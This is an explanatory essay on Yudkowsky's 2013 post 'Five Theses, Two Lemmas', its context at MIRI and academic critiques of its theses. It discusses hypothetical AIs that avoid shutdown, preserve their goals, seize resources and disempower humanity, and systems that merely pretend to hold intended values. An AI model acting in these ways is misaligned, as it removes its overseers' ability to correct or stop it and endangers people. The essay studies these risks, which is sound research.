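# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Five Theses, Two Lemmas" (2013)

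## What the post said and why MIRI published it

*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* is a blog post of about 1,150 words in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized why he expected self-improving artificial intelligence to go badly unless someone did a great deal of work first. He published it on 5 May 2013 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He had founded the institute in 2000, under another name, to speed up the development of AI. Within a few years he came to worry that future AI systems might far exceed human intelligence and endanger people, and the institute shifted its focus to that danger.

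Yudkowsky opened by saying that MIRI's main fear was that nobody knew how to build a self-modifying AI with "known, stable preferences", rather than that "bad" actors would build a self-improving AI before "good" ones did. If the preferences are known, the builders can tell what the system will try to bring about, and if they are also stable, it will still be trying to bring that about after it has rewritten its own code. A team that can secure neither property ends up with a machine whose aims it did not choose, whether the team is well-meaning or malicious. Yudkowsky gave this as the reason MIRI did research and encouraged others to do it, instead of trying to stop bad actors from creating AI.

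He then offered to derive this view, and several of MIRI's other strategic views, from five theses on "purely factual questions about AI". The derivation uses a few terms that the post leaves mostly unexplained.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. An agent with such a function chooses the action with the highest expected score. For each action *a* it multiplies the score U(*o*) of every outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

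EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

Yudkowsky's stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI for which U is the number of paperclips in existence. Paperclips are its *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. It also seeks metal and energy, but only because they lead to paperclips, so these are *instrumental goals*. *Friendly AI* was MIRI's name for the opposite case. In a strategy statement published a few weeks before the post, MIRI (2013) defined it as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values". A chatbot would not qualify just by being polite, and a system with excellent goals would not qualify if it might lose them the next time it modified itself.

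### MIRI in spring 2013

The strategy statement describes MIRI in the middle of a reorganization. It had recently dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute, and had given up two of its three activities, keeping only research. A new organization, CFAR, took over its rationality training courses, and Singularity University acquired the Singularity Summit, the annual conference through which the institute had reached most of its audience.

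After consulting more than twenty outside advisers during planning from January to March, MIRI also decided to shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI and to put less effort into public outreach. It cut back on outreach because it doubted that doing more would achieve much, and because research groups at Oxford and Cambridge, which had prestige that MIRI lacked, were expanding their own.

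Until then MIRI had done several kinds of research. Some of it explained existing ideas to newcomers, and some was strategic, covering how AI would develop and which interventions might help. The work on Friendly AI itself involved both philosophical and mathematical problems. One philosophical problem was how to extrapolate human values, which MIRI thought was so confusing that nobody could yet state it crisply. The mathematical problems included the "Löbian obstacle", in which Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes it hard for an AI to trust the successors it builds. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones over time.

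MIRI also chose mathematics for practical reasons. Good philosophy and good strategic analysis were hard to buy, while mathematicians would look at a clearly stated problem whether or not they cared about its purpose. The first research workshop, in November 2012, had four participants and produced a new kind of probabilistic logic. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, reported in *MIRI's April newsletter* that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had seen and commented on a draft of that result within hours. MIRI expected its later workshops to be small too, with four to eight people at a cost of about $5,000 each.

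The same statement offers the best clue to why a post like Yudkowsky's was useful. MIRI wrote that strategic research on AI risk often fails to get academic attention, partly because it depends on assumptions that other researchers may not share. Its four examples were causal functionalism (roughly, the view that a mind is a matter of causal organization and not of the material it runs on), agnosticism about when advanced AI will arrive, value fragility, and the orthogonality thesis. The last two were among Yudkowsky's five theses the following month. So MIRI knew that its case rested on premises an outsider could reasonably question. A mathematician could work on the Löbian obstacle without accepting any of these premises, but anyone who asked why MIRI wanted the obstacle removed would need to see them written down.

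This is an inference, since Yudkowsky gave no motive in the post except to sum up MIRI's "basic strategic views", but it fits how MIRI used the post. In *MIRI May Newsletter*, Muehlhauser presented it to supporters under the heading "MIRI's Mission in Five Theses and Two Lemmas". In July, MIRI's *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013) counted it among six new analyses on the blog, next to an appeal for donations. MIRI had decided in April not to invest much in expository work that year, but it also credited its short explanations with reaching thousands of visitors to its website, and a post this short needed very few resources.

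MIRI also had reasons for its new strategy besides Yudkowsky's argument. In October 2013, he and Muehlhauser discussed the strategy with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI recorded and published the conversation. Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI should do it. Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would make the technical progress, but said that his own reasons were more varied. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build Friendly AI, and he thought that technical problems would attract more capable people and more academic interest than strategic ones. Someone who doubted one or two of the five theses could still find much of this persuasive.

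### The outline of the argument

The post has three layers. Yudkowsky named the theses and lemmas himself; he only numbered the two implications, so their labels here are descriptive.

| Layer | Name | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Intelligence explosion | A sufficiently smart AI can make itself far smarter in a short time |
| Thesis | Orthogonality | Great ability can go with almost any final goals, good or bad |
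| Thesis | Convergent instrumental goals | Most final goals give an AI a reason to take resources, so harm needs no malice |
| Thesis | Complexity of value | Human preferences have no short description, so an AI will not hit on them by luck |
| Thesis | Fragility of value | Goals that are nearly right can still lose nearly all of the value |
| Lemma | Indirect normativity | A hand-picked list of good ideas will fail; the AI has to work out what is right by modelling and idealizing human judgment |
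| Lemma | Large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness | Friendly AI is possible, but takes much more work than a careless self-improving AI |
| Implication | Early research | Foundational work on these problems should start as soon as possible |
| Implication | A lead for the careful | A Friendly AI project needs some advantage over sloppier competitors |

Yudkowsky used "lemma" more loosely than mathematicians do, for whom it means a proved result that helps prove a larger one. He wrote first that "we think" the theses imply the lemmas, and then that they "seem to imply" them. Muehlhauser dropped the hedge when he summarized the post for the newsletter, writing that, according to Yudkowsky, the theses "imply" the lemmas. The original wording is the accurate one, because the post does not derive the lemmas from the theses.

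Readers can partly reconstruct how the lemmas follow from the theses. Yudkowsky described indirect normativity as the way to deal with the complexity and fragility of value, so the first lemma rests mainly on those two theses. For the second lemma, he cited orthogonality to show that a Friendly AI can exist. He then argued that an intelligence explosion might begin with systems too crude to preserve their own goals, so a Friendly AI would have to meet a higher standard than the bare minimum. Neither lemma names the thesis about convergent instrumental goals, but that thesis explains why an AI with badly chosen goals would compete with people for matter and energy, when it might otherwise be merely useless.

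The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both good and bad outcomes. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to create, stresses that the thesis is a claim about which designs are possible. These include AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice, and the thesis doesn't specify which kind a human researcher would want to build or how likely either is. Yet the first lemma holds that programming an AI with a grab-bag of good-sounding ideas *will* lead to a bad outcome. To get from "possible" to "will", Yudkowsky needs strong forms of the complexity and fragility theses to be true. He also needs a view about how engineers will give an AI its goals, and none of the five theses supplies one.

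The step from the lemmas to the strategy also has gaps. Yudkowsky described the theses as purely factual, but both implications are claims about what ought to happen, so he was also relying on the judgment that a future shaped by human values is worth a lot of effort to secure. Few readers will object to that judgment, but more might object to his closing claim that less careful projects will, by default, have an advantage too large for "casual altruism" to overcome. This is an empirical claim about competition between AI developers, and it does not follow from the theses, which are about minds and values.

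Yudkowsky mostly cited other works to support his claims. Each thesis comes with an illustration or two (a wrong digit in a phone number, a galaxy full of happy beings that still needs energy) and ends with a line of references. Including the references for the lemmas and implications, he cited ten works. He wrote four of them himself, and Muehlhauser co-authored two more. Only the first three theses have outside support, from the philosophers David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. For complexity of value, he cited only his own work and work by Muehlhauser and a co-author, and for fragility only his own. In 2013 the value theses had been through much less scrutiny from people outside MIRI's circle, though this does not make them wrong.

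### Four theses or five

One of the post's ten references was a new 93-page technical report by Yudkowsky, which MIRI had announced on 29 April, six days before the post, in *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013). *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines whether an AI that reinvests its intelligence in improving itself would get growing or shrinking returns. Yudkowsky digresses in Section 1.3 to summarize the debate about what AIs would want because, he explains, readers who believe that a sufficiently powerful AI is bound to kill everyone may find it hard to think calmly about growth curves.

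That summary lists four "major theses": the intelligence explosion, orthogonality, complexity of value and instrumental convergence, which the post calls convergent instrumental goals. It does not list fragility of value separately, though the idea was not new. MIRI had included value fragility among its contested assumptions in April, and the post traces it to something Yudkowsky wrote in 2009. The report's complexity thesis partly covers fragility. Yudkowsky added there that telling an AI to "just make humans happy", or giving it any other compressed principle, will not suffice. In the post he moved that warning into the first lemma and made fragility a separate thesis.

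Separating the two claims is an improvement, because someone can accept that human values are complex without accepting that a small mistake in them would be ruinous. A complex description might tolerate errors well, just as a photograph is still recognizable with a few wrong pixels.

In other places the report is fuller than the post. Its version of the intelligence explosion thesis adds that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI may largely determine the future. Yudkowsky left this out of the thesis in the post, although his second strategic implication depends on it. If the first such AI did not have a decisive influence, it would matter much less whether a careful project finished before a careless one. The report also lists avoiding changes to one's own future preferences as a convergent strategy, while the post mentions only matter and energy.

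The conclusions differ as well. Yudkowsky inferred a "very large utility differential" from the four theses together, meaning that the future goes enormously better if people solve two design problems in time for the first AI to undergo an intelligence explosion. They have to build a self-improving AI with stable preferences that its designers can specify, and transfer human values into it. The post adds claims about how hard these problems are to solve and who is likely to get there first.

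The post may well have expanded the report's list from four theses to five, but the dates do not quite prove it. The PDF in circulation was last modified on 13 September 2013, four months after the post. Some version of the section existed before that revision, because readers commented on section 1.3, on the orthogonality thesis and on a footnote about paperclip maximizers in the discussion thread of *New report*, the post on the forum LessWrong where Yudkowsky introduced the paper. They numbered the footnote 11, but it is number 15 in the September text. The September text also still describes a paper by Armstrong as forthcoming, while the post cites it as a work of 2013, which suggests that Yudkowsky drafted the passage earlier. None of this shows that the April version had exactly four theses.

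Yudkowsky also suggested that the list of five might be incomplete. In the October conversation, while explaining why tests on a weaker system are little evidence of how a more powerful one will behave, he remarked that his worry "probably needs to be some kind of additional thesis, like the context change thesis". He gave the example of a policy that works 10,000 times in simulation and then runs once in the real world. The real run is drawn from a different distribution, so the record of success guarantees less than it seems to. Superintelligence would be an extreme case, since it would change many conditions that nobody had been able to vary beforehand, and every self-modification would be a chance for the system's goals to go permanently wrong. The remark fills a gap in the post, because the five theses don't explain why ordinary testing would not catch an error in an AI's goals. Fragility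 of value means that even a small error could be disastrous, but it is a serious threat only if the builders fail to find it in time.

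## Intelligence explosion, orthogonality and convergent instrumental goals

### Intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. In his MIRI post, Yudkowsky claimed that a sufficiently smart AI would get "large, reinvestable cognitive returns" from things it can do quickly, such as improving its own algorithms or buying or stealing server time. He thought it would become extremely intelligent before it ran out of quick things to do.

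Either claim could be true without the other. An AI might double its research ability in a week, use up every quick improvement, and then wait years for new chip factories. Or the improvements might go on almost without limit but take a decade each. In both cases people would have time to respond.

The post gives no numbers, but in his technical report Yudkowsky borrowed a quantity from nuclear physics, the multiplication factor *k*. In a reactor, *k* is roughly the number of new neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. For an AI, it is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If the first improvement is worth one unit and *k* stays constant, the total gain is

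1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

At *k* = 0.5 the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, twice the first gain. At *k* = 0.9 it levels off at 10. When *k* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and the total keeps growing. At *k* = 1.1 it is nearly 16 after ten rounds and more than 1,100 after fifty. Yudkowsky called growth with *k* below 1 a "fizzle", with *k* slightly above 1 "combustion", and with *k* far above 1 and little delay between rounds an "explosion".

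The delay matters as much as *k* does. Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor of 1942 had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the other neutrons had reached the same *k* by themselves, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not offer this as evidence about AI, but it explains why the post emphasizes short timescales. An AI can rewrite code or rent servers in days, while chip factories take years. The claim about very high levels is then a prediction that *k* will stay above 1 even after large gains in capability.

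That bet fails if improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Yudkowsky himself set out a severe version of this objection. In many search problems, exponentially more computing produces only linear gains, so suppose that *w* units of work on self-improvement return log(*w*). Reinvesting the return gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first reinvestment raises the return only from 6.908 to 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing.

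Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, made a milder version of the same point with a formula of Bostrom's, in which intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it, *O*, divided by its resistance to improvement, *R*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

If *O* rises in proportion to *I* while *R* stays fixed, *I* grows exponentially. If *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, the increases in *O* and *R* cancel out and *I* grows at a constant rate. Benthall thought *R* would probably rise, at least for prediction, which is a large part of intelligence. A system cannot improve the accuracy of its computations once they are perfect, its hardware limits their speed, and it has to get better data from the outside world.

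These limits exist, but they would prevent an explosion only if AI systems were already close to them, which Benthall did not show. The post also allows for an AI that buys more hardware. Steady growth might still be very fast, since the formula does not set the rate. Benthall called the argument less than decisive.

Yudkowsky answered the logarithmic version with evolutionary history. If each gain in brainpower had been exponentially harder to achieve than the last, *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer to evolve from *Homo erectus* than *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, but it did not. People also could not reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons or bigger brains, whereas an AI could make comparable improvements to itself. He admitted in a footnote that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is also about natural selection, which may be a poor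 guide to software research.

The question is now partly testable, because AI systems do some AI research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that most people its author meets at the leading labs write code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have them write the tests too. That is a big change, but coding is only part of the job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks.

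AI systems have done worse at open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports early evidence of this from two case studies. It argues that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, but that in much of AI research it isn't. The examples in *An apple picking model for AI R&D* are consistent with this. In AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, agents found real improvements by adjusting the constants of a training algorithm, and even by changing the random seed. Karpathy did not count this as groundbreaking research yet, and found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

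These examples show only which kinds of work agents can do. To measure *k*, someone would have to work out how much an AI's contributions speed up the making of the next AI. Ho and Whitfill, who work at Epoch, argue that the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

AI already speeds up AI research, while people still supply many of the ideas. This is weaker than what Yudkowsky claimed, but it does not refute him, because he was writing about a "sufficiently smart" AI and never said how smart that is. Nobody has yet observed where the quick improvements run out at very high levels of intelligence.

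### Orthogonality

According to the orthogonality thesis, a vastly more intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily have good values, which makes the prospect of one more worrying. In Yudkowsky's version, there are so many possible minds that, for nearly any preferences one could name, some mind has them and is also powerful and good at getting what it prefers.

The post cites Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) for the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, on which nearly every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be a superb planner, and that planning ability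 is what matters for predicting what an AI would do.

In his report, Yudkowsky argued for the orthogonality thesis by showing how to construct a paperclip maximizer. The construction starts with a system that can predict how many paperclips would exist if it took a given action. Good predictions require knowledge of physics, factories and people, but not a preference for paperclips. The system is then set up to compare many actions and use its motors to carry out the one with the highest predicted number of paperclips. The result is an agent that makes paperclips, and it becomes more effective as its predictions improve. The same design would work for staples or human welfare, given a way to score them.

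Anyone who rejects the thesis has to explain why some goal would make this construction fail. Armstrong argued in *General Purpose Intelligence* that if no efficient agent could have a certain goal, then a human society trying to build such an agent would have to fail, even with strong reasons to succeed, huge resources and a million years to spend. Armstrong allowed exceptions. An agent that wants to be stupid will not stay clever for long, and one that takes twenty years to check what its goal is can't function.

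The construction leaves open whether every goal is equally easy to build into an efficient machine. Arbital's article distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that a paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among the possible designs, from a strong form, that it need not be any more complicated or inefficient than other agents. According to the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought there was a significant chance that only some goals would survive self-reflection in powerful AIs with limited computing power. The failure of orthogonality would then be bad news if the surviving goals did not include ones friendly to humans, which they might not.

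Even the strong form doesn't predict which goals AIs will have. If an AI could have any goal, it doesn't follow that designers who aim for a particular one will get a random one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of making a similar leap, from the claim that a hostile AI is possible to the suggestion that one is likely. Armstrong had avoided this. He wrote that a specific team will build the first advanced AIs with specific methods and aims, so for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

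*Instrumental Convergence*, a more recent text in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, openly makes the further claim that current methods can produce AIs with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers can hardly predict or shape. This claim is about how companies train AI, so it needs evidence from training.

A different objection is that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the case to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect that would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals (orthogonality). They accepted both, but thought that escaping human control takes general intelligence, which is like the human kind but greater, while orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence,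 the ability to find means to given ends. If the senses differ, the conclusion does not follow.

They also thought that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout would not save the argument. People can reflect on their goals and revise them on ethical grounds, so an AI with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too, and might give up making paperclips. An AI with only instrumental intelligence might be like the programs that already play chess and Go better than any human, which are no threat because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

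Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, provided it covers enough domains. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer could reflect on its goal. But to decide whether to change that goal, it would need a standard for comparing goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystem preservation would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would usually refuse.

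Häggström described an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer then changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

This answers Müller and Cannon for an agent with one fixed standard, but much of the argument's force comes from defining the agent that way. When a biologist asked why the AI could not recognize a worthier goal and switch to it, Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer. That is correct, but it leaves open whether a real, trained AI would have such a fixed standard. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied without relying on the definition. They argued that plenty of people with general intelligence have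 threatened large parts of humanity without any moral transformation, so it is hard to see why AI systems would be different.

### Convergent instrumental goals

Yudkowsky thought some of an AI's behavior was predictable even if it could have almost any final goal, because most final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. In his example, building a galaxy full of happy beings takes matter and energy, and so does making paperclips. Because "you are made of atoms it can use for something else," a powerful AI could be dangerous without being hostile.

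The post applies this claim to most goals but not all, which leaves room for a safe AI. The orthogonality thesis implies that an agent can also have a final preference against doing any particular thing, and an AI that loves people will not want to take them apart for their atoms.

Bostrom's longer list of convergent goals includes resources, survival, better thinking, better technology and keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent has a reason to keep its goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Bostrom also noted exceptions to this, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

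Mathematicians can test part of this. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes, simple models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal one collects the most reward possible. They asked what optimal policies have in common across different rewards.

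For example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and then settle in either of two other states. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. With nine alternatives to shutdown and ten different rewards, shutdown is best in one-tenth of the arrangements.

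The general proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose that going right gives the agent a copy of every option it would have on the left, plus some extra ones. If an assignment of rewards makes left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right makes right better. So at least as many arrangements favor right, the side with more options, as favor left. In the theorems, "most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, with every shuffle counted equally.

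Turner and colleagues also defined power, as the average reward an agent could get from a state onwards if its goals were drawn at random:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The fraction in front of the expression keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

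The theorems imply that agents that maximize their average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. For example, in a version of Pac-Man without its usual scoring, most reward functions still make it best to avoid dying immediately.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite models where the agent can see the whole state. They conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also pointed out that designers try to choose good rewards, so counting every shuffle of the rewards equally may not reflect the rewards people actually specify.

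*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) drops the requirement of optimality and extends the result to many kinds of decision-maker that a change of parameters can redirect towards different outcomes. It applies the result to trained AI on the condition that the AI optimizes its training reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't do this in general. We therefore learn much more from the theorems about ideal agents than about any existing model.

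In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argued against the thesis even for ideally rational agents. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become one, because it takes time and they might fail. Similarly, resources could be useful to an AI without being worth the trouble of acquiring. An AI that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop new technology first.

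Gallow then imagined an AI with randomly chosen desires and calculated that it would tend to favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and offer more choices later. Gallow found no general tendency to seek survival, resources or self-improvement. These results support what Turner and colleagues found about keeping options open, but conflict with most of Bostrom's list.

Bales and colleagues noted that these negative results depend on the desires being random, which real AI systems' desires may not be. Gallow accepted that this was the right assumption to challenge, and asked critics which other distribution of desires would make power-seeking likely. Defenders of the thesis usually have in mind open-ended, long-term goals, for which more resources nearly always help, and the milk delivery is neither open-ended nor long-term. They need to show that training tends to produce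 the kind of goals they have in mind.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argued that even an AI that seeks power might not seek enough of it to cause a catastrophe. He gave himself as an example: he would find more money useful, but would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and a proof that they would keep their options open is far from enough to show that. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne made a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating every rival, perhaps because they care somewhat about foreigners' welfare.

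The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book replies, in effect, that if even some of an AI's preferences can never be fully satisfied, it will always have a use for more of the universe and a reason to stop people from building a competitor. But this assumes that the AI has such preferences and does not care enough about people to hold back. The post itself makes an exception for an AI that does care, which would behave differently.

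Bostrom and Gallow agree on goal preservation, but it also has critics. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Häggström's paperclip maximizer suggests an answer. It decides whether to drop its goal while it still has that goal, so it ranks dropping it, like every other action, by the number of paperclips that will follow.

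Researchers have also studied how trained systems behave. Bales and colleagues describe an AI that learned to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It picked up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept collecting them in places with no monsters, where they were useless. Training can therefore make a system seek a resource, but this one did so without working out what would serve its goal, which is the reasoning the thesis assumes. According to *The Veto Variable*, researchers have measured power-seeking in grid worlds, small simulations in which an agent moves between squares. It is still unknown whether the most advanced models treat being shut down as something to avoid.

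## Complexity and fragility of value, and indirect normativity

Yudkowsky used his last two theses to argue that nobody will build an AI that cares about people by luck or by rough approximation.

### Complexity of value

The complexity thesis relies on a measure that takes its name from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops:

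K(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : program *p* prints *x* }

The digits 01 repeated 500,000 times make a sequence of a million digits, but the 18-character Python program `print("01"*500000)` produces it. A million coin flips, written as zeros and ones, almost never have a program much shorter than the sequence itself, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than one such sequence in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter.

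In his MIRI post, Yudkowsky claimed that it takes "a large chunk of Kolmogorov complexity" to describe even idealized human preferences. He thought that what people should do remains complex even in reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by revising their judgments and principles until they fit together. This is a stronger claim than saying that people's everyday preferences are messy. The first million digits of pi look messy too, but a short program can print them. If Yudkowsky is right, human preferences don't reduce to a simple rule such as "more pleasure, less pain", even after people have thought them through.

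Yudkowsky had argued for this in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) and did not repeat the argument in the post. The essay describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets the device to favor outcomes that put her far from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If the user forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition still allows other bad outcomes, because the user also cares about her health, her state of mind and, to some extent, the family dog. He concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

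The story makes it plausible that no short list of rules is enough, but it doesn't show how long the full description would be. A reader who thinks only pleasure and pain matter could reply that the dog and the trauma count only because of the suffering involved. That reader would still have to define pleasure and pain, but might need far fewer bits than Yudkowsky expected.

In a 2024 comment on the essay, Yudkowsky guessed that the description might take a few tens of thousands of bits, and used 13,333 as a stand-in. He added that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would be approximately the same problem. This makes sense if an AI's utility function is random, the case he discussed in the post. Coin flips produce a particular 100-bit string about once in 10³⁰ tries, so a match by luck is extremely unlikely even at the low end of his range.

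But no developer picks an AI's goals by flipping coins. The calculation also assumes that only one string would lead to a good future. If many slightly different value systems would do so, the odds improve by an amount that depends on how fragile value is.

### Fragility of value

Yudkowsky illustrated the fragility of value with his phone number. Dialing nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to him. He also imagined an alien species that shares almost all human values but has a much lower setting for boredom. It might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience over and over, with slightly different pixel colors. Yudkowsky thought such a future would lose almost all its value, and that several other dimensions of value are just as indispensable.

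The phone number happens to show that something can be fragile without being complex. Ten digits contain only about 33 bits of information, yet one wrong digit makes them useless. Complex values, for their part, need not be fragile. Suppose that a future has ten dimensions of value, such as friendship and novelty, each with a score *v* between 0 and 1. Its total value might be the average of the scores, or it might be their product:

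V(sum) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*₁₀) / 10

V(product) = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*₁₀

Both formulas have the same ten ingredients and take about the same number of bits to describe, but mistakes affect them very differently.

| Mistake | Value left under the sum | Value left under the product |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension falls to 0 | 90% | 0% |
| One dimension falls to 0.9 | 99% | 90% |
| All ten fall to 0.99 | 99% | about 90% |
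| All ten fall to 0.9 | 90% | about 35% |

So the fragility thesis is mostly a claim about how values combine. Readers who find the aliens' future nearly worthless are in effect multiplying novelty by the other values, while those who think that future would still be rather good are adding novelty to them.

The second and third rows of the table illustrate an objection from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she observed that Yudkowsky's examples remove a component of value entirely, which tells us little about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, she wrote, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, although a child drawing from memory might. Grace thought that forgetting boredom was like the child's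 mistake, since people might make it when writing down human values from memory, and that writing values down this way had seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it did in the age of deep learning.

She also argued that human values form a region rather than a point, since people would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection. A future controlled by an AI whose values fell inside that region might be no worse than one controlled by some other person. Grace admitted that nobody knows how close an AI's values need to be to human values. She acknowledged that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

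The analogy with faces has a weakness. An image generator has to produce a typical face, whereas a powerful optimizer looks for whatever scores highest, which may be nothing like the examples it learned from. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) called this idea (extremal Goodhart) the closest thing he had seen to a formal argument for fragility.

Suppose an AI ranks plans by their true value plus some error. Among a hundred ordinary plans, true values range from 0 to 10 and no error is larger than 1, so the top-ranked plan is within 2 points of the best one. If the AI then searches a trillion strange plans, nearly all worth 0, and overrates a few of them by 1,000, one of those few will rank first, and it will probably be worthless.

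The harder the search, the more it selects for the AI's mistakes. But the example is built on the assumption that some errors are huge, and Carlsmith did not consider the argument airtight. He thought that anyone making it needs to say much more about when and why a slightly wrong utility function stops tracking the true one.

Carlsmith also worried that the fragility argument proves too much. Some of his friends endorse futures of endlessly repeated bliss, or of perfect experiences inside a simulation, and Yudkowsky considers both nearly worthless. If every small difference in values is disastrous under extreme optimization, then most people are paperclip maximizers relative to one another. Carlsmith suspected that many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips. Anyone who agrees must assume either that people's values converge when they reflect, which nobody has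 shown, or that many small differences are harmless. If small differences between people can be harmless, some between people and AIs might be too.

### Indirect normativity

Yudkowsky's lemma on indirect normativity begins by warning that an AI with the final goal to "make people happy" would turn their pleasure centers up to maximum. That goal covers only one thing people care about, and a maximizer has no reason to preserve the others. In the model with ten dimensions, it would raise one score to 1 and might let the other nine fall to 0. Only 10% of the value would then remain even if value is the sum of the scores, so this failure does not depend on value being especially fragile. Adding other things people care about to the goal helps only until the AI finds something the goal still omits.

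His alternative was for the AI to work out the right thing to do by observing people, modeling how they make decisions, and then idealizing those decisions. For example, it could determine what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew and understood their own minds. In the burning building, such an AI would need no rule about gas mains, because it could predict that the user would reject the explosion if they knew it would happen.

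Indirect normativity deals with the complexity of human values by moving the information out of the program and into data about humans. Mathematicians write K(V | D) for the length of the shortest program that produces V when it can read the data D. Human values V may take a great many bits to write out from scratch, but far fewer if D is a detailed record of human beings, just as a short call number can locate a long book in a library. Yudkowsky also hoped that the method would make the programmers' own morals less important, so that two projects that did it correctly might get about equally good results even if one had researchers who were 20% nicer and kinder.

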